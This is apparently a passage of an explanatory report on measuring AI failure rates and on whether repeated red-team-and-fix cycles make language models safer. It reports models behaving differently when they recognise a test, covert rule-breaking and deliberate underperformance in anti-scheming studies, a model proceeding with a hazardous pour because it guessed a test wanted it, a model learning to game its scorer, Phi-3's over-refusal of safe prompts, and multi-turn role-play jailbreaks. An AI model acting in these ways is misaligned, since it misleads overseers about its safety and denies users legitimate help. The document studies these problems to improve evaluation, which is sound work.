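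Researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates with less testing. Jones and colleagues ran each prompt many times to estimate how likely it was to produce a failure. They found that the highest probability grows predictably as the number of prompts increases, which let them extrapolate from a small test to a larger one. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts can warn of a failure nobody has seen yet, but they are much too rough to show that a fix has halved the failure rate.

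Another approach is to make the failure more common, measure its rate, and use that to calculate the original rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used this method to estimate rates as low as a few in 100,000 from only 1,024 labelled outputs. Most estimates were close to the rates found by direct counting. Labelling the same number of ordinary outputs would usually have found no failures. But the tests covered only short pieces of code, and the method may not work as well for long conversations.

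### Running each test more than once

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a single clean retest is weak evidence that a fix worked. If the agent makes a false promise in one of every five runs of a conversation, it has an 80% chance of passing a single retest without any fix. It would take 14 clean runs in a row to bring the chance of passing without a fix below 5%.

To measure how much this matters, Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times and estimated the chance that four runs would all be right. If c of the six answers are right, this chance is the number of ways to choose four right answers divided by the number of ways to choose any four, or C(c, 4)/C(6, 4). A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on a single try, but only 5/15, or 33%, on four. They then multiplied the results for the four prompts in each family to get the chance that all 16 runs would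 be right.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they had only an 86% chance of being right on all 16 tries. Small differences between models also grew when all 16 tries had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

Not all of these failures were random. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, so if its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 right in about 70% of families. It did so in 92%, because most of its mistakes were on a few prompts that it got wrong every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts it failed only sometimes. One rerun exposes a prompt that always fails, but a developer can easily mistake an intermittent failure for a fixed one.

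These percentages are not failure rates for everyday questions, since Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that had already tripped up at least one model.

The settings also have to stay the same. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from a low to a high amount of reasoning before it answered, its score on all 16 runs rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. A team that found a failure at the low setting and retested at the high one could easily think its fix had worked.

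### Using the same test too often

Suppose a team makes 20 versions of the agent, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and tests each on 500 cases. A version will fail 25 times on average, but if the results are independent, the best of the 20 will typically fail only about 16 times by chance, an apparent rate of 3.2%. If the team releases that version and reports its test score, it will claim to have cut failures by more than a third, even though the version will still fail on about 5% of new cases.

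The bias can grow when each new version depends on earlier test results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with made-up data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They gave each record 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They then built a classifier from 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training set and the held-out set. It scored over 63% on the held-out set because they had already used that set to choose the attributes.

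A fix-and-retest cycle can leak even more information than this, because a developer who reads and fixes every failed case learns much more about the test than one who sees only a score. If results improve steadily over many rounds, part of the gain may therefore come from fitting the system to the test.

The simplest remedy is to use new test cases every time, but collecting and labelling them is expensive. Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout* instead. The developer can use the training data freely but can consult the held-out set only through a program that compares a version's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program reports this and reveals almost nothing else. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, the program stops returning results.

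This makes the developer's results less precise. In the experiment with random labels, the reusable holdout prevented the false result, but its answers could be off by up to four percentage points, which is as large as the refund agent's failure rate before the fix. Making the answers ten times as precise would take about a hundred times as many test cases, and a larger budget also takes more cases. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a design that reveals even less, because it answers only yes or no.

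*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a remedy for machine learning competitions, where contestants submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. On an ordinary leaderboard, a contestant gaming the system can inflate their score by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of entries. With the Ladder, the possible error grows far more slowly, roughly with the cube root of the logarithm of that number.

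However, developers learn nothing from the Ladder about versions that don't set a new record, so they can't tell a slightly better version from a much worse one. This makes it a poor tool for finding regressions. Its guarantee also needs a lot of data, since halving the possible error takes about eight times as many test cases. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data needed also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. A company where many teams use the same test set would have a similar problem if each team had its own leaderboard.

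Overusing a test doesn't always do much damage. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a real contest with 200 teams and 1,785 scored entries, even though the contest used an ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that people who only check whether a new entry is clearly better than their previous best are already following the Ladder's rule.

### When the grader is wrong

Few developers can afford to have people read 30,000 conversations, so they often use another model as the grader. A grader can miss failures and can also flag good answers. If it catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good answers, then

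measured failure rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true rate. Suppose a grader catches 90% of the agent's false promises and wrongly flags 1% of its good answers. If a fix reduces the true rate from 4% to 0.1%, the measured rate goes from about 4.6% to 1.1%. Failures have become 40 times rarer, but they appear to have become only about four times rarer. Nearly all the remaining "failures" are good answers that the grader has flagged by mistake.

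A fix can also make the grader miss more failures. If the agent starts making vaguer promises, such as "we'll put this right", and the grader catches only 30% of them, the measured rate falls from 4.6% to 2.2% even if the agent misleads as many customers as before.

Small changes in a grader's instructions can greatly change its results. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether other models' answers showed that they knew they were being tested. When it scored answers from 0 to 3, with instructions to choose the lower score if unsure, it found some sign of this in about 3–6% of answers from post-trained models. When it scored the same answers from 0 to 100, it found signs in 57–67%. For models before post-training, the figures were under 1% and 9–15%. Both scales indicate that post-training had an effect, but they give very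 different estimates of how common the behaviour became.

Developers should therefore check a sample of the grader's decisions, including answers that it passed. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers that their grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had marked wrong. It flagged only 3% of them as possibly right. This suggests that few good answers were among those marked wrong, but the review couldn't find bad answers marked right. For a retest, people should check answers from both the old and new versions, ideally without knowing which version produced each answer.

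### When the model recognises the test

Even a perfect grader can judge only what the model does during the test, and models other than GPT-5.2 can also usually recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three AI companies did better than its predecessors.

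Experiments confirm that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), researchers asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war in various situations. A cue that this was an alignment test lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that telling models about a test greatly reduced the bias that the test measured.

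Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model safer. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. In one run, the model decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with a hazardous pour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when they presented requests as hypothetical.

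A model's ability to recognise tests is a particular problem for retests because it can change between the first test and the second. Li and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested 20% of the time early in its training and 80% later on. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured failure rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.2%. If it recognises 80%, the rate is 2.8%. The failure seems about a third as common, but the model still misbehaves 10% of the time in real use.

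### A result that is hard to read

This problem affects an attempt to stop models from scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models, including o3, to reason about written rules against scheming before acting. They then tested the models for *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a task. After the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the models also reasoned more often about being tested.

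To find out whether this affected the result, Schoen and colleagues compared the models' behavior with and without such reasoning, and found that covert actions were less common when the models reasoned that they were in a test. Heidari and colleagues conclude that part of the measured improvement may therefore be due to the models' awareness of the tests. That awareness had also risen sharply during earlier training meant to make a model more capable, so the anti-scheming training was not its only possible cause.

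The training may still have made the models much less inclined to scheme. But the 0.4% combines runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't, so it is a poor estimate of how often the model would act covertly in real use.

Later studies have looked at the same question in other models without repeating the original before-and-after comparison, and Heidari and colleagues describe the results as mixed. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that awareness of being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety test. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that it had little effect on several open reasoning models. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how tests are designed, and the models then scored as safer without ever mentioning that they were being tested. Developers therefore can't rule out the problem just by searching a model's reasoning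 for remarks about tests.

Williams and colleagues ran Schoen and colleagues' tests on GPT-5.2, along with tests for cheating on tasks. In 62% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type of test, the model reasoned about someone overseeing or judging it. It did so in 0.12% of real ChatGPT conversations.

Replaying real conversations avoids much of this problem for everyday failures, but it is less useful for scheming. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. There are therefore few real conversations involving such tasks to replay, and a model suddenly given one has good reason to suspect a test.

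## Should failure rates be expected to fall as cycles accumulate?

Developers make hundreds of fixes, and each retest concerns one of them. Since the 1960s, engineers who test aircraft parts, weapons and ordinary software have studied whether such fixes together make a product steadily more reliable, which they call *reliability growth*. Their theory gives good reasons to expect failure rates to fall as developers repeat the cycle. It also predicts that each improvement will take more testing than the last, and it depends on assumptions that often don't hold for AI.

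### Diminishing returns

In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane published data on complex aircraft accessories that manufacturers were testing, fixing and testing again. When he plotted the total number of failures against the total testing time, with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fell roughly on a straight line. A 2015 report by the US National Academies traces reliability growth modelling back to this observation. L. H. Crow later turned it into a statistical model, which the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised. In the Crow-AMSAA model,

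N(t) = λt^β

In the equation N(t) = λt^β, t is the total testing time so far across all versions of the product, and N(t) is the expected number of failures up to that point. The constant λ is the expected number of failures in the first hour. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, λβt^(β−1), which stays constant if β is 1, falls if β is below 1, and rises if β is above 1.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.6. The product fails about 63 times in the first 1,000 hours and 251 times by hour 10,000. At hour 1,000 it is failing about once every 26 hours, and at hour 10,000 about once every 66 hours. Ten times the testing has cut the failure rate by a factor of only about 2.5. Halving the rate takes about 5.7 times the cumulative testing, and halving it again takes 32 times the original amount.

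An average over the whole test understates how reliable an improving product has become. In an example from NIST, the US standards agency, a system failed eight times in a 1,500-hour test, or about once every 188 hours. But the failures became less frequent, and the model's estimate for the end of the test is 333 hours between failures. That estimate is rough because it is based on only eight failures.

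Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12, while the estimated time to the next failure grew by a factor of less than four. They report seeing these diminishing returns consistently in their own work. This is probably because testers tend to run into the most frequent failures first. Once developers have fixed those, the next ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

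### Will the failures run out?

The failure rate in the Crow-AMSAA model keeps falling, but the total number of failures has no limit. Other models assume that a product starts with a fixed number of faults, so developers can eventually fix them all. *Software Reliability and Safety* (Tian, 2023) describes the Jelinski-Moranda model as one of the earliest of this kind. In that model, the failure rate is proportional to the number of faults that remain. If a program has 100 faults and each causes a failure once every 1,000 hours on average, the program starts out failing once every 10 hours. Each repair lowers the rate by 1% of its original value.

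The Goel-Okumoto model (1979) is a continuous version of this:

N(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The failure rate at time t is abe^(−bt), where a is the expected number of faults at the start and b is the rate at which each fault causes failures. The model assumes *perfect repair*, meaning that developers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure and add no new ones.

With a = 100 and b = 0.001 per hour, the Goel-Okumoto model closely matches the earlier example for the first 1,000 hours. The two curves are never more than about six failures apart in that time, so a team would have trouble telling which one its product was following. After that they separate:

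| | Crow-AMSAA | Goel-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| Failures by hour 1,000 | 63 | 63 |
| Average time between failures at hour 1,000 | 26 hours | 27 hours |
| Failures by hour 10,000 | 251 | 100 |
| Average time between failures at hour 10,000 | 66 hours | About 220,000 hours |

A good fit to past failures is therefore a poor basis for a long forecast. The National Academies panel accepted growth models for planning tests and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. It declined to support using them for prediction without thorough validation, which it expected would regularly show that the models fail to predict beyond the very near future. Some of the weapons programmes it reviewed hardly improved, and it described cases in which reliability levelled off far below the target while testers kept finding new failure modes.

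### Repairs that fail or add faults

Most growth models assume perfect repair or average out the setbacks. They can easily be adjusted for repairs that do nothing. If 20% of repairs leave the fault in place, developers need an average of 1.25 attempts per fault. In the Goel-Okumoto model, it then takes 25% more testing to reach the same failure rate, but the rate still falls towards zero.

Repairs that add faults can slow the fall in the failure rate or stop it entirely. Suppose each repair removes one fault and adds r new ones on average, all about as frequent as the old. In the Goel-Okumoto model, the failure rate then falls in proportion to e^(−b(1−r)t), where b is the rate at which testing detects each fault and t is testing time. If r is 0.25, developers will need about 133 repairs to clear a program that starts with 100 faults. If r is 1, they will add faults as quickly as they remove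 them, and the failure rate won't fall however long they continue.

New features also add faults. If a company's updates add ten faults a month and developers fix each one after its first failure, the product will eventually settle at ten failures a month, because developers will be fixing faults as fast as updates add them. More testing before release could catch some faults earlier, but more cycles of the same kind would not lower the failure rate.

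These calculations assume that new faults resemble old ones. But a repair to a rare fault could introduce a frequent or dangerous one, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix could do. They also cite evidence that the reliability of some large programs levels off after a long series of fixes. By then, a fix is as likely to make the program worse as better.

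### Many rare failure modes

Even if every repair is perfect, how far the failure rate falls depends on how failures are distributed across failure modes. Imagine two customer service agents that each fail in 1% of conversations. The *single-fault agent* has one failure mode, such as promising refunds for late parcels. The *many-fault agent* has 1,000 failure modes, each occurring in one conversation in 100,000. Developers fix each mode the first time they see it.

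A failure mode with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not appearing in n conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the developers of the single-fault agent have almost certainly found and fixed its only problem. Each of the many-fault agent's failure modes has a 90% chance of not having appeared yet. Its developers have made about 95 successful repairs, but the agent still fails in 0.9% of conversations.

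| Conversations | Chance that the single-fault agent still has its fault | Share of the many-fault agent's failures that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 90% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% |

The number of repairs is therefore a poor measure of progress. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) describes a similar result from two releases of a large commercial system. Nearly all the faults that testers found before release were in modules that then had almost no failures in use. One possible explanation is that testers had examined those modules more thoroughly, but Fenton and Neil had no data on testing effort to check this.

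Most products probably have both common and rare failure modes. Suppose a product has one mode that occurs once in 100 uses, four that occur once in 1,000, 16 that occur once in 10,000, and so on. Each tenfold increase in testing removes the modes at roughly one more frequency level. The number of failures found then grows about fourfold and the failure rate falls by a factor of 2.5, as in the Crow-AMSAA example with β = 0.6. If there were only one mode at each level, the same increase in testing would cut the failure rate tenfold.

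*A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) reports that at Siemens, each fault's failure rate was a roughly constant fraction of the previous fault's. Faults that rarely caused failures were much more common in data that E. N. Adams of IBM published in 1984. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. A small share of the faults caused most of the failures that users experienced. Adams concluded that fixing those few faults early brought most of the benefit. Adams also concluded that once a program had been in use for a long time, a typical customer would do better to wait for most problems to occur than to install every fix in advance. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?* notes that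 this data set is tiny, but is one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software.

Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), worked out how bad the remaining failure rate could be without knowing how common each fault is. A fault that causes failures at rate x survives testing for time t with probability e^(−xt), so on average it contributes xe^(−xt) to the failure rate afterwards. Very frequent faults contribute little because they have almost certainly gone, and very rare ones contribute little because they seldom cause trouble. The contribution is greatest when x = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. For a product with N faults, the expected failure rate is therefore at most

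N/(et)

For the many-fault agent, the bound is 0.37% after 100,000 conversations, which matches the agent's actual failure rate. After 10,000 conversations the bound is 3.7%, which is too high to be useful because the agent's failure rate started at 1%. When Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with test data from a set of experimental programs with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were at least as long as the bound predicted. To use it on a new product, however, a developer must estimate the number of faults, including those nobody has found.

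For the most dangerous systems, even a long run without failures isn't enough to show that the failure rate is acceptably low. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. Regulators often require critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing alone would take about a billion failure-free hours to support that figure, or 114,000 years on a single machine. The rule of three leads to a similar conclusion.

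### Which assumptions hold for AI?

A big advantage of a popular AI product is that it gets so much use. If the many-fault agent had a million conversations a day, nearly all its failure modes would appear on the first day, but developers would have to notice them. If they noticed and fixed only one failure in every 1,000, about 99% of the modes would remain after that day, and 37% would remain after 100 days. Few users report failures and many of the reports are vague, so a large number of conversations does not necessarily provide many useful tests.

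The models also assume that faults are separate and that developers can remove them one at a time. That is reasonable for a wrong line of code, but a language model uses the same weights for everything, so retraining it on one failure can change how often it fails in other ways. Retraining can reduce other failures, as when recordings from one village help a speech recogniser understand children in the next, or it can undo earlier repairs. A single fault is also harder to define in a language model. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that engineers usually define a software failure as a departure from the specification, but language models have no specification in that sense. Researchers often count factual errors or disagreement with human experts instead.

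Repairs to a language model also tend to make a failure less likely without eliminating it. One of the growth models that the US military uses accounts for this by giving each repair a *fix effectiveness factor*, the share of a mode's failures that the repair prevents. If a mode causes failures in 4% of conversations and the factor is 0.8, the repair lowers the rate to 0.8%. This probably describes retraining better than an assumption of perfect repair would. But the factor often comes from expert opinion, and the National Academies panel warns that this limits how much anyone should trust the resulting forecast.

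Failure rates also depend on the conditions of use. The panel gives the example of a system that engineers test and fix at low temperatures, then test at high ones. It may fail more often in the second test even though it has fewer faults. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a language model's reliability likewise depends on who uses it. Differences among users may partly explain why failure rates varied so much while a single GPT-5 model was in use.

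Bishop and Bloomfield argue that their bound will still hold in the long run if a program's uses vary in a regular cycle, although the failure rate will rise whenever users reach a less-tested part of the program. The argument might apply to a tax chatbot that gets the same rush of questions every spring. It is less likely to apply to an AI agent whose users keep finding new jobs for it.

The biggest difference may be that AI companies regularly replace the whole model. Someone who repairs a program usually leaves most of it alone, so past testing is still evidence about the parts that haven't changed. A replacement language model may have none of the old faults and many new ones. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, treat retraining as a kind of repair, but they warn that evidence about reliability expires when the model, its tools or the documents it retrieves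 change. Developers do carry over their regression suites and training examples, but they can't assume that the new model's failure rate will continue the old model's trend.

### Driverless-car tests

California's records of self-driving car tests are among the best public data for studying reliability growth in AI. Companies that test these cars with a safety driver must report every *disengagement*, in which the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or the driver needs to take over. They must also report how far each car drives, so researchers can calculate disengagements per mile.

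In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) analysed 479 disengagements by cars from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox between December 2017 and November 2019. They adjusted for mileage and fitted each company's record with three standard growth curves and a more flexible curve that could follow almost any pattern. Disengagement rates appeared to fall for Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI and stay flat for Zoox.

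Pan and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote that study, later reanalysed the same data using monthly totals. The ranges in the last column come from their standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Rate per 1,000 miles, start to end (Hong and colleagues) | Change per month (Pan and colleagues) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | About 0.1 to 0.05 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
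| Cruise | 154 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 10 to 0.1 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.6 throughout | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Both analyses show improvement at Cruise and Pony AI. At Cruise, the estimated rate halved about every ten months. Waymo's trend is less certain because its monthly totals varied about twice as much as the simplest statistical model assumes. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could not rule out that Waymo's rate had stayed the same. They recommend that a company with such a result keep monitoring and not report progress. Waymo may still have improved, since a fall of 2.1% a month would add up to about 40% over two years.

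Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is less impressive than it looks because the starting rate of 10 is very uncertain. All its disengagements in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little. None of the three standard curves fitted its record well, and the curve that fitted best differed between companies. Both findings are reasons not to trust a forecast from a curve chosen in advance.

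A company's disengagement rate can fall without its cars becoming safer. Disengagements are not crashes, and they don't include dangerous behaviour that the safety driver failed to notice. A company could also lower its rate by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to take over less readily. Hong and colleagues had no data on speed or on whether the cars were on busy streets or freeways. The mileage and disengagement counts also don't show which software fixes caused the improvement. The results fit the idea that repeated cycles reduce failures, but they don't test it.

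### Language models

Researchers have begun to apply reliability theory to other kinds of AI. Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Faddi and colleagues, who repeatedly retrained a small image classifier while attacking it with altered pictures. Growth models tracked the misclassifications better when they included the kind and strength of the attack and the training settings. But the classifier's accuracy could fall before recovering, so it improved less smoothly than a standard growth curve implies.

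Much of the recent work on the reliability of language models concerns how to measure it at a given time. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* defines reliability as the probability of completing a specified number of future tasks without failure. Counting tasks is more useful than counting hours of operation for a chatbot, which works only when someone prompts it. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) allows for failures that depend on what happened earlier. It uses a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between states that observers can't see directly.

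Neither approach can show whether a series of fixes is working without a record of failures over time. Pan and colleagues report that researchers still lack such a record for AI agents in real use. It would need to include every failure, the number of hours worked or tools used, the version of the model and its software, and each repair. With that record, they argue, developers could fit the same kinds of curves used for cars. Public collections of AI incidents can't replace it because they record only failures. For language models, outsiders mostly have test scores from before and after rounds of training.

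## Do repeated rounds of breaking and fixing make language models safer?

After several rounds of breaking and fixing, models usually give far fewer harmful answers to the kinds of prompts that testers tried, and often to other kinds as well. It is unclear whether the repetition causes this improvement, because every round also adds training data. A single large round might have worked just as well.

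### How the method developed

The phrase "build it, break it, fix it" comes from contests in writing secure software. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a classifier that detects offensive messages. The researchers first trained the classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Paid online workers then tried to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. Once the workers had produced 1,000, the researchers retrained the classifier on them and asked the workers to beat the new version. They did this three times. Workers succeeded at an average of 4.56 out of five challenges in the first round and 1.6 in the third.

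For comparison, the researchers trained other classifiers on 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. They tested both kinds on messages not used in training, using the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most offensive messages and raises few false alarms. On the attackers' messages, the classifier trained on attacks scored 67.6 out of 100, against 41.8 for the one trained on ordinary messages. On ordinary offensive messages, it scored slightly lower, at 83.7 against 88.0. On the Wikipedia comments, the share of its alarms that were correct also fell, from 85% before the three rounds to 71% after them.

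The third round improved the classifier only against the newest attacks, and its score on attacks from the first two rounds fell slightly. As soon as the researchers let the workers reply within a conversation, the workers found a new weakness, and their average score rose back to 2.89. For example, when a person mentioned a love of reading, one worker replied "reading the menu doesnt count", which is insulting only in context.

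Three rounds may be too few to show what repetition can do. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), using a task unrelated to safety, deciding whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. Workers wrote 550 sentences per round under each of three conditions: with no model to fool, while trying to fool a model that stayed the same throughout, and while trying to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

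The researchers then trained a model on each collection and tested it on about 1,000 questions that experts wrote without trying to fool any particular model. For the first four rounds, the ordinary sentences were the best training data. After 20 rounds, the sentences aimed at the updated model were the best, producing a model with 84.4% accuracy and 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences. People got 93.2% right. But all the questions concerned the same ten paragraphs as the training data. On two outside test sets, none of the three collections noticeably improved on the original model.

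*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) is about situations where a single failure could be catastrophic. As a harmless stand-in, the researchers, mostly from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to make a language model continue stories without injuring any characters. A classifier rejected any continuation that seemed to contain an injury.

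The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds, using a different method each time. Contractors first wrote examples by hand, then GPT-3 paraphrased them, and finally contractors rewrote story snippets with a tool that suggested changes. Every version of the classifier trained on 166,210 snippets, because the researchers removed one ordinary snippet for each adversarial one they added. By the end, contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a failure, up from 13 for the original classifier. Without the tool, they needed 44 minutes, up from 20.

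On ordinary stories, the three rounds made no measurable difference. Of 100,033 new snippets, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. With so few misses, the test could hardly have shown an improvement. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to their strict settings, under which the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. The attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, so most of the remaining failures were probably old ones that the rounds had not fixed.

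### Models as attackers

By 2023, researchers were also using language models to write the attacks, an approach OpenAI has since developed further in a system called GPT-Red. In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) started with a version of Meta's LLaMA that had no specific safety training. In each round, an attacking model wrote new prompts resembling those that had worked before, and the target model answered them. Two scoring models rated the answers for safety and helpfulness. The researchers then trained the target on its own best answers and the attacker on its successful prompts.

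MART is unusual in reporting results for every round. The table shows how often the safety-scoring model scored the target's answers as unsafe.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the researchers' own collection | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompts from a separate Anthropic dataset | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |

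On both tests, the first round accounted for about 60% of the total improvement and the fourth for no more than 4%, much as the theory of diminishing returns would predict. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because the attacker's prompts were working only about 10% of the time, which left too little to train on. They thought further progress would need other kinds of attack or human red teamers. The attacker may have stopped producing new kinds of prompts, so its low success rate is weak evidence that the target had few weaknesses left.

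The scoring model had also helped choose the target's training examples, so Ge and colleagues asked people to judge the answers too. On the researchers' own prompts, the share of answers that people judged unsafe fell from 17.2% to 8.0%. That is a reduction of about 54%, compared with 85% by the scoring model's ratings. The scoring model was stricter than the human judges before the four rounds and more lenient afterwards, which suggests that the target had partly learned to give answers that scored well. Still, the share that people judged unsafe also fell on the Anthropic prompts, from 12.1% to 4.9%. Helpfulness scores on the researchers' own test dropped by only 3–4% between the first and fourth rounds.

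### Microsoft's Phi-3

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a break-fix cycle for a family of commercial models, the smallest of which can run on a phone. Each cycle had five stages:

1. The developers collected safety training data. Some came from public datasets, with improvements such as new answers from GPT-4, and some they made specifically for problems that the red team had reported.
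2. They trained the model on this data mixed with general data, first by fine-tuning and then by preference training.
3. They tested many versions for safety and quality and chose release candidates.
4. A separate red team within Microsoft attacked the candidates. Its members imitated both typical users who ask directly for harmful content and more determined users who try to get around a model's safeguards.
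5. The developers used the test results and the red team's findings to decide what the next round should fix.

After several rounds, Microsoft's Phi-3 models produced harmful content 75% less often on average than versions with no safety training, when tested on a set of the red team's prompts. This is good evidence that the safety training as a whole worked, but much weaker evidence that repeating it helped. Microsoft says the repeated cycle dealt with many more risks than a single fine-tuning job typically can. That is plausible, but the company reports no results for a model that received the same amount of safety data in one round.

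The prompts were not a fully independent test either, because the developers had made some of their training data in response to the same red team's findings. The prompts were also deliberately difficult, so they can't show how often ordinary users would see harmful content. The differences were much smaller on one of Microsoft's automated tests, which used other models to try to talk the target out of its safety rules. The Phi-3 models failed in 11–12% of cases, compared with 15% for Phi-2, an earlier model that refused hardly any unsafe requests.

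The Phi-3 models also refused many requests that they should have answered. XSTest, a benchmark for this problem, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts but also 26.4% of the safe ones. Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% and 12.4%. Models that refuse more unsafe prompts commonly refuse more safe ones too, but the trade-off can be smaller than this. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and only 2.4% of the safe ones.

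Long conversations remained a problem, as they had been for the offensive-message classifier. In August 2024, Microsoft released Phi-3.5-MoE, a multilingual successor. The red team tested it in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and found that it usually refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted well-known tricks. But when testers used role-play over several turns, the model produced violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages. The red team already knew about this kind of attack, because they had tested the earlier Phi-3 models with multi-turn conversations.

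### ReSI, a cycle that chooses its own training

The developers of Phi-3 decided how to train each version themselves. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) largely automated that decision in *ReSI*. ReSI stands for "recursive safety improvement", although only the model changes from round to round, not the method used to improve it.

In each round, three attack programs first search for prompts that make the current model give unsafe answers. ReSI then runs small training trials with different combinations of attack data and training method, and repeats up to two of the best at full scale. GPT-4o, the research agent, proposes and revises the training plans. If a new version refuses too many harmless requests, ReSI can add harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. If it follows instructions less well than before, ReSI can add general training data or train more gently.

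A new version must then pass a gate with three conditions:

- Attacks succeed less often than on the current model, measured on 128 held-out requests.
- Its rate of answering harmless requests is no more than three percentage points below the original model's, measured on 50 requests.
- Its score for following instructions is no more than three points below the original model's, measured on 50 prompts.

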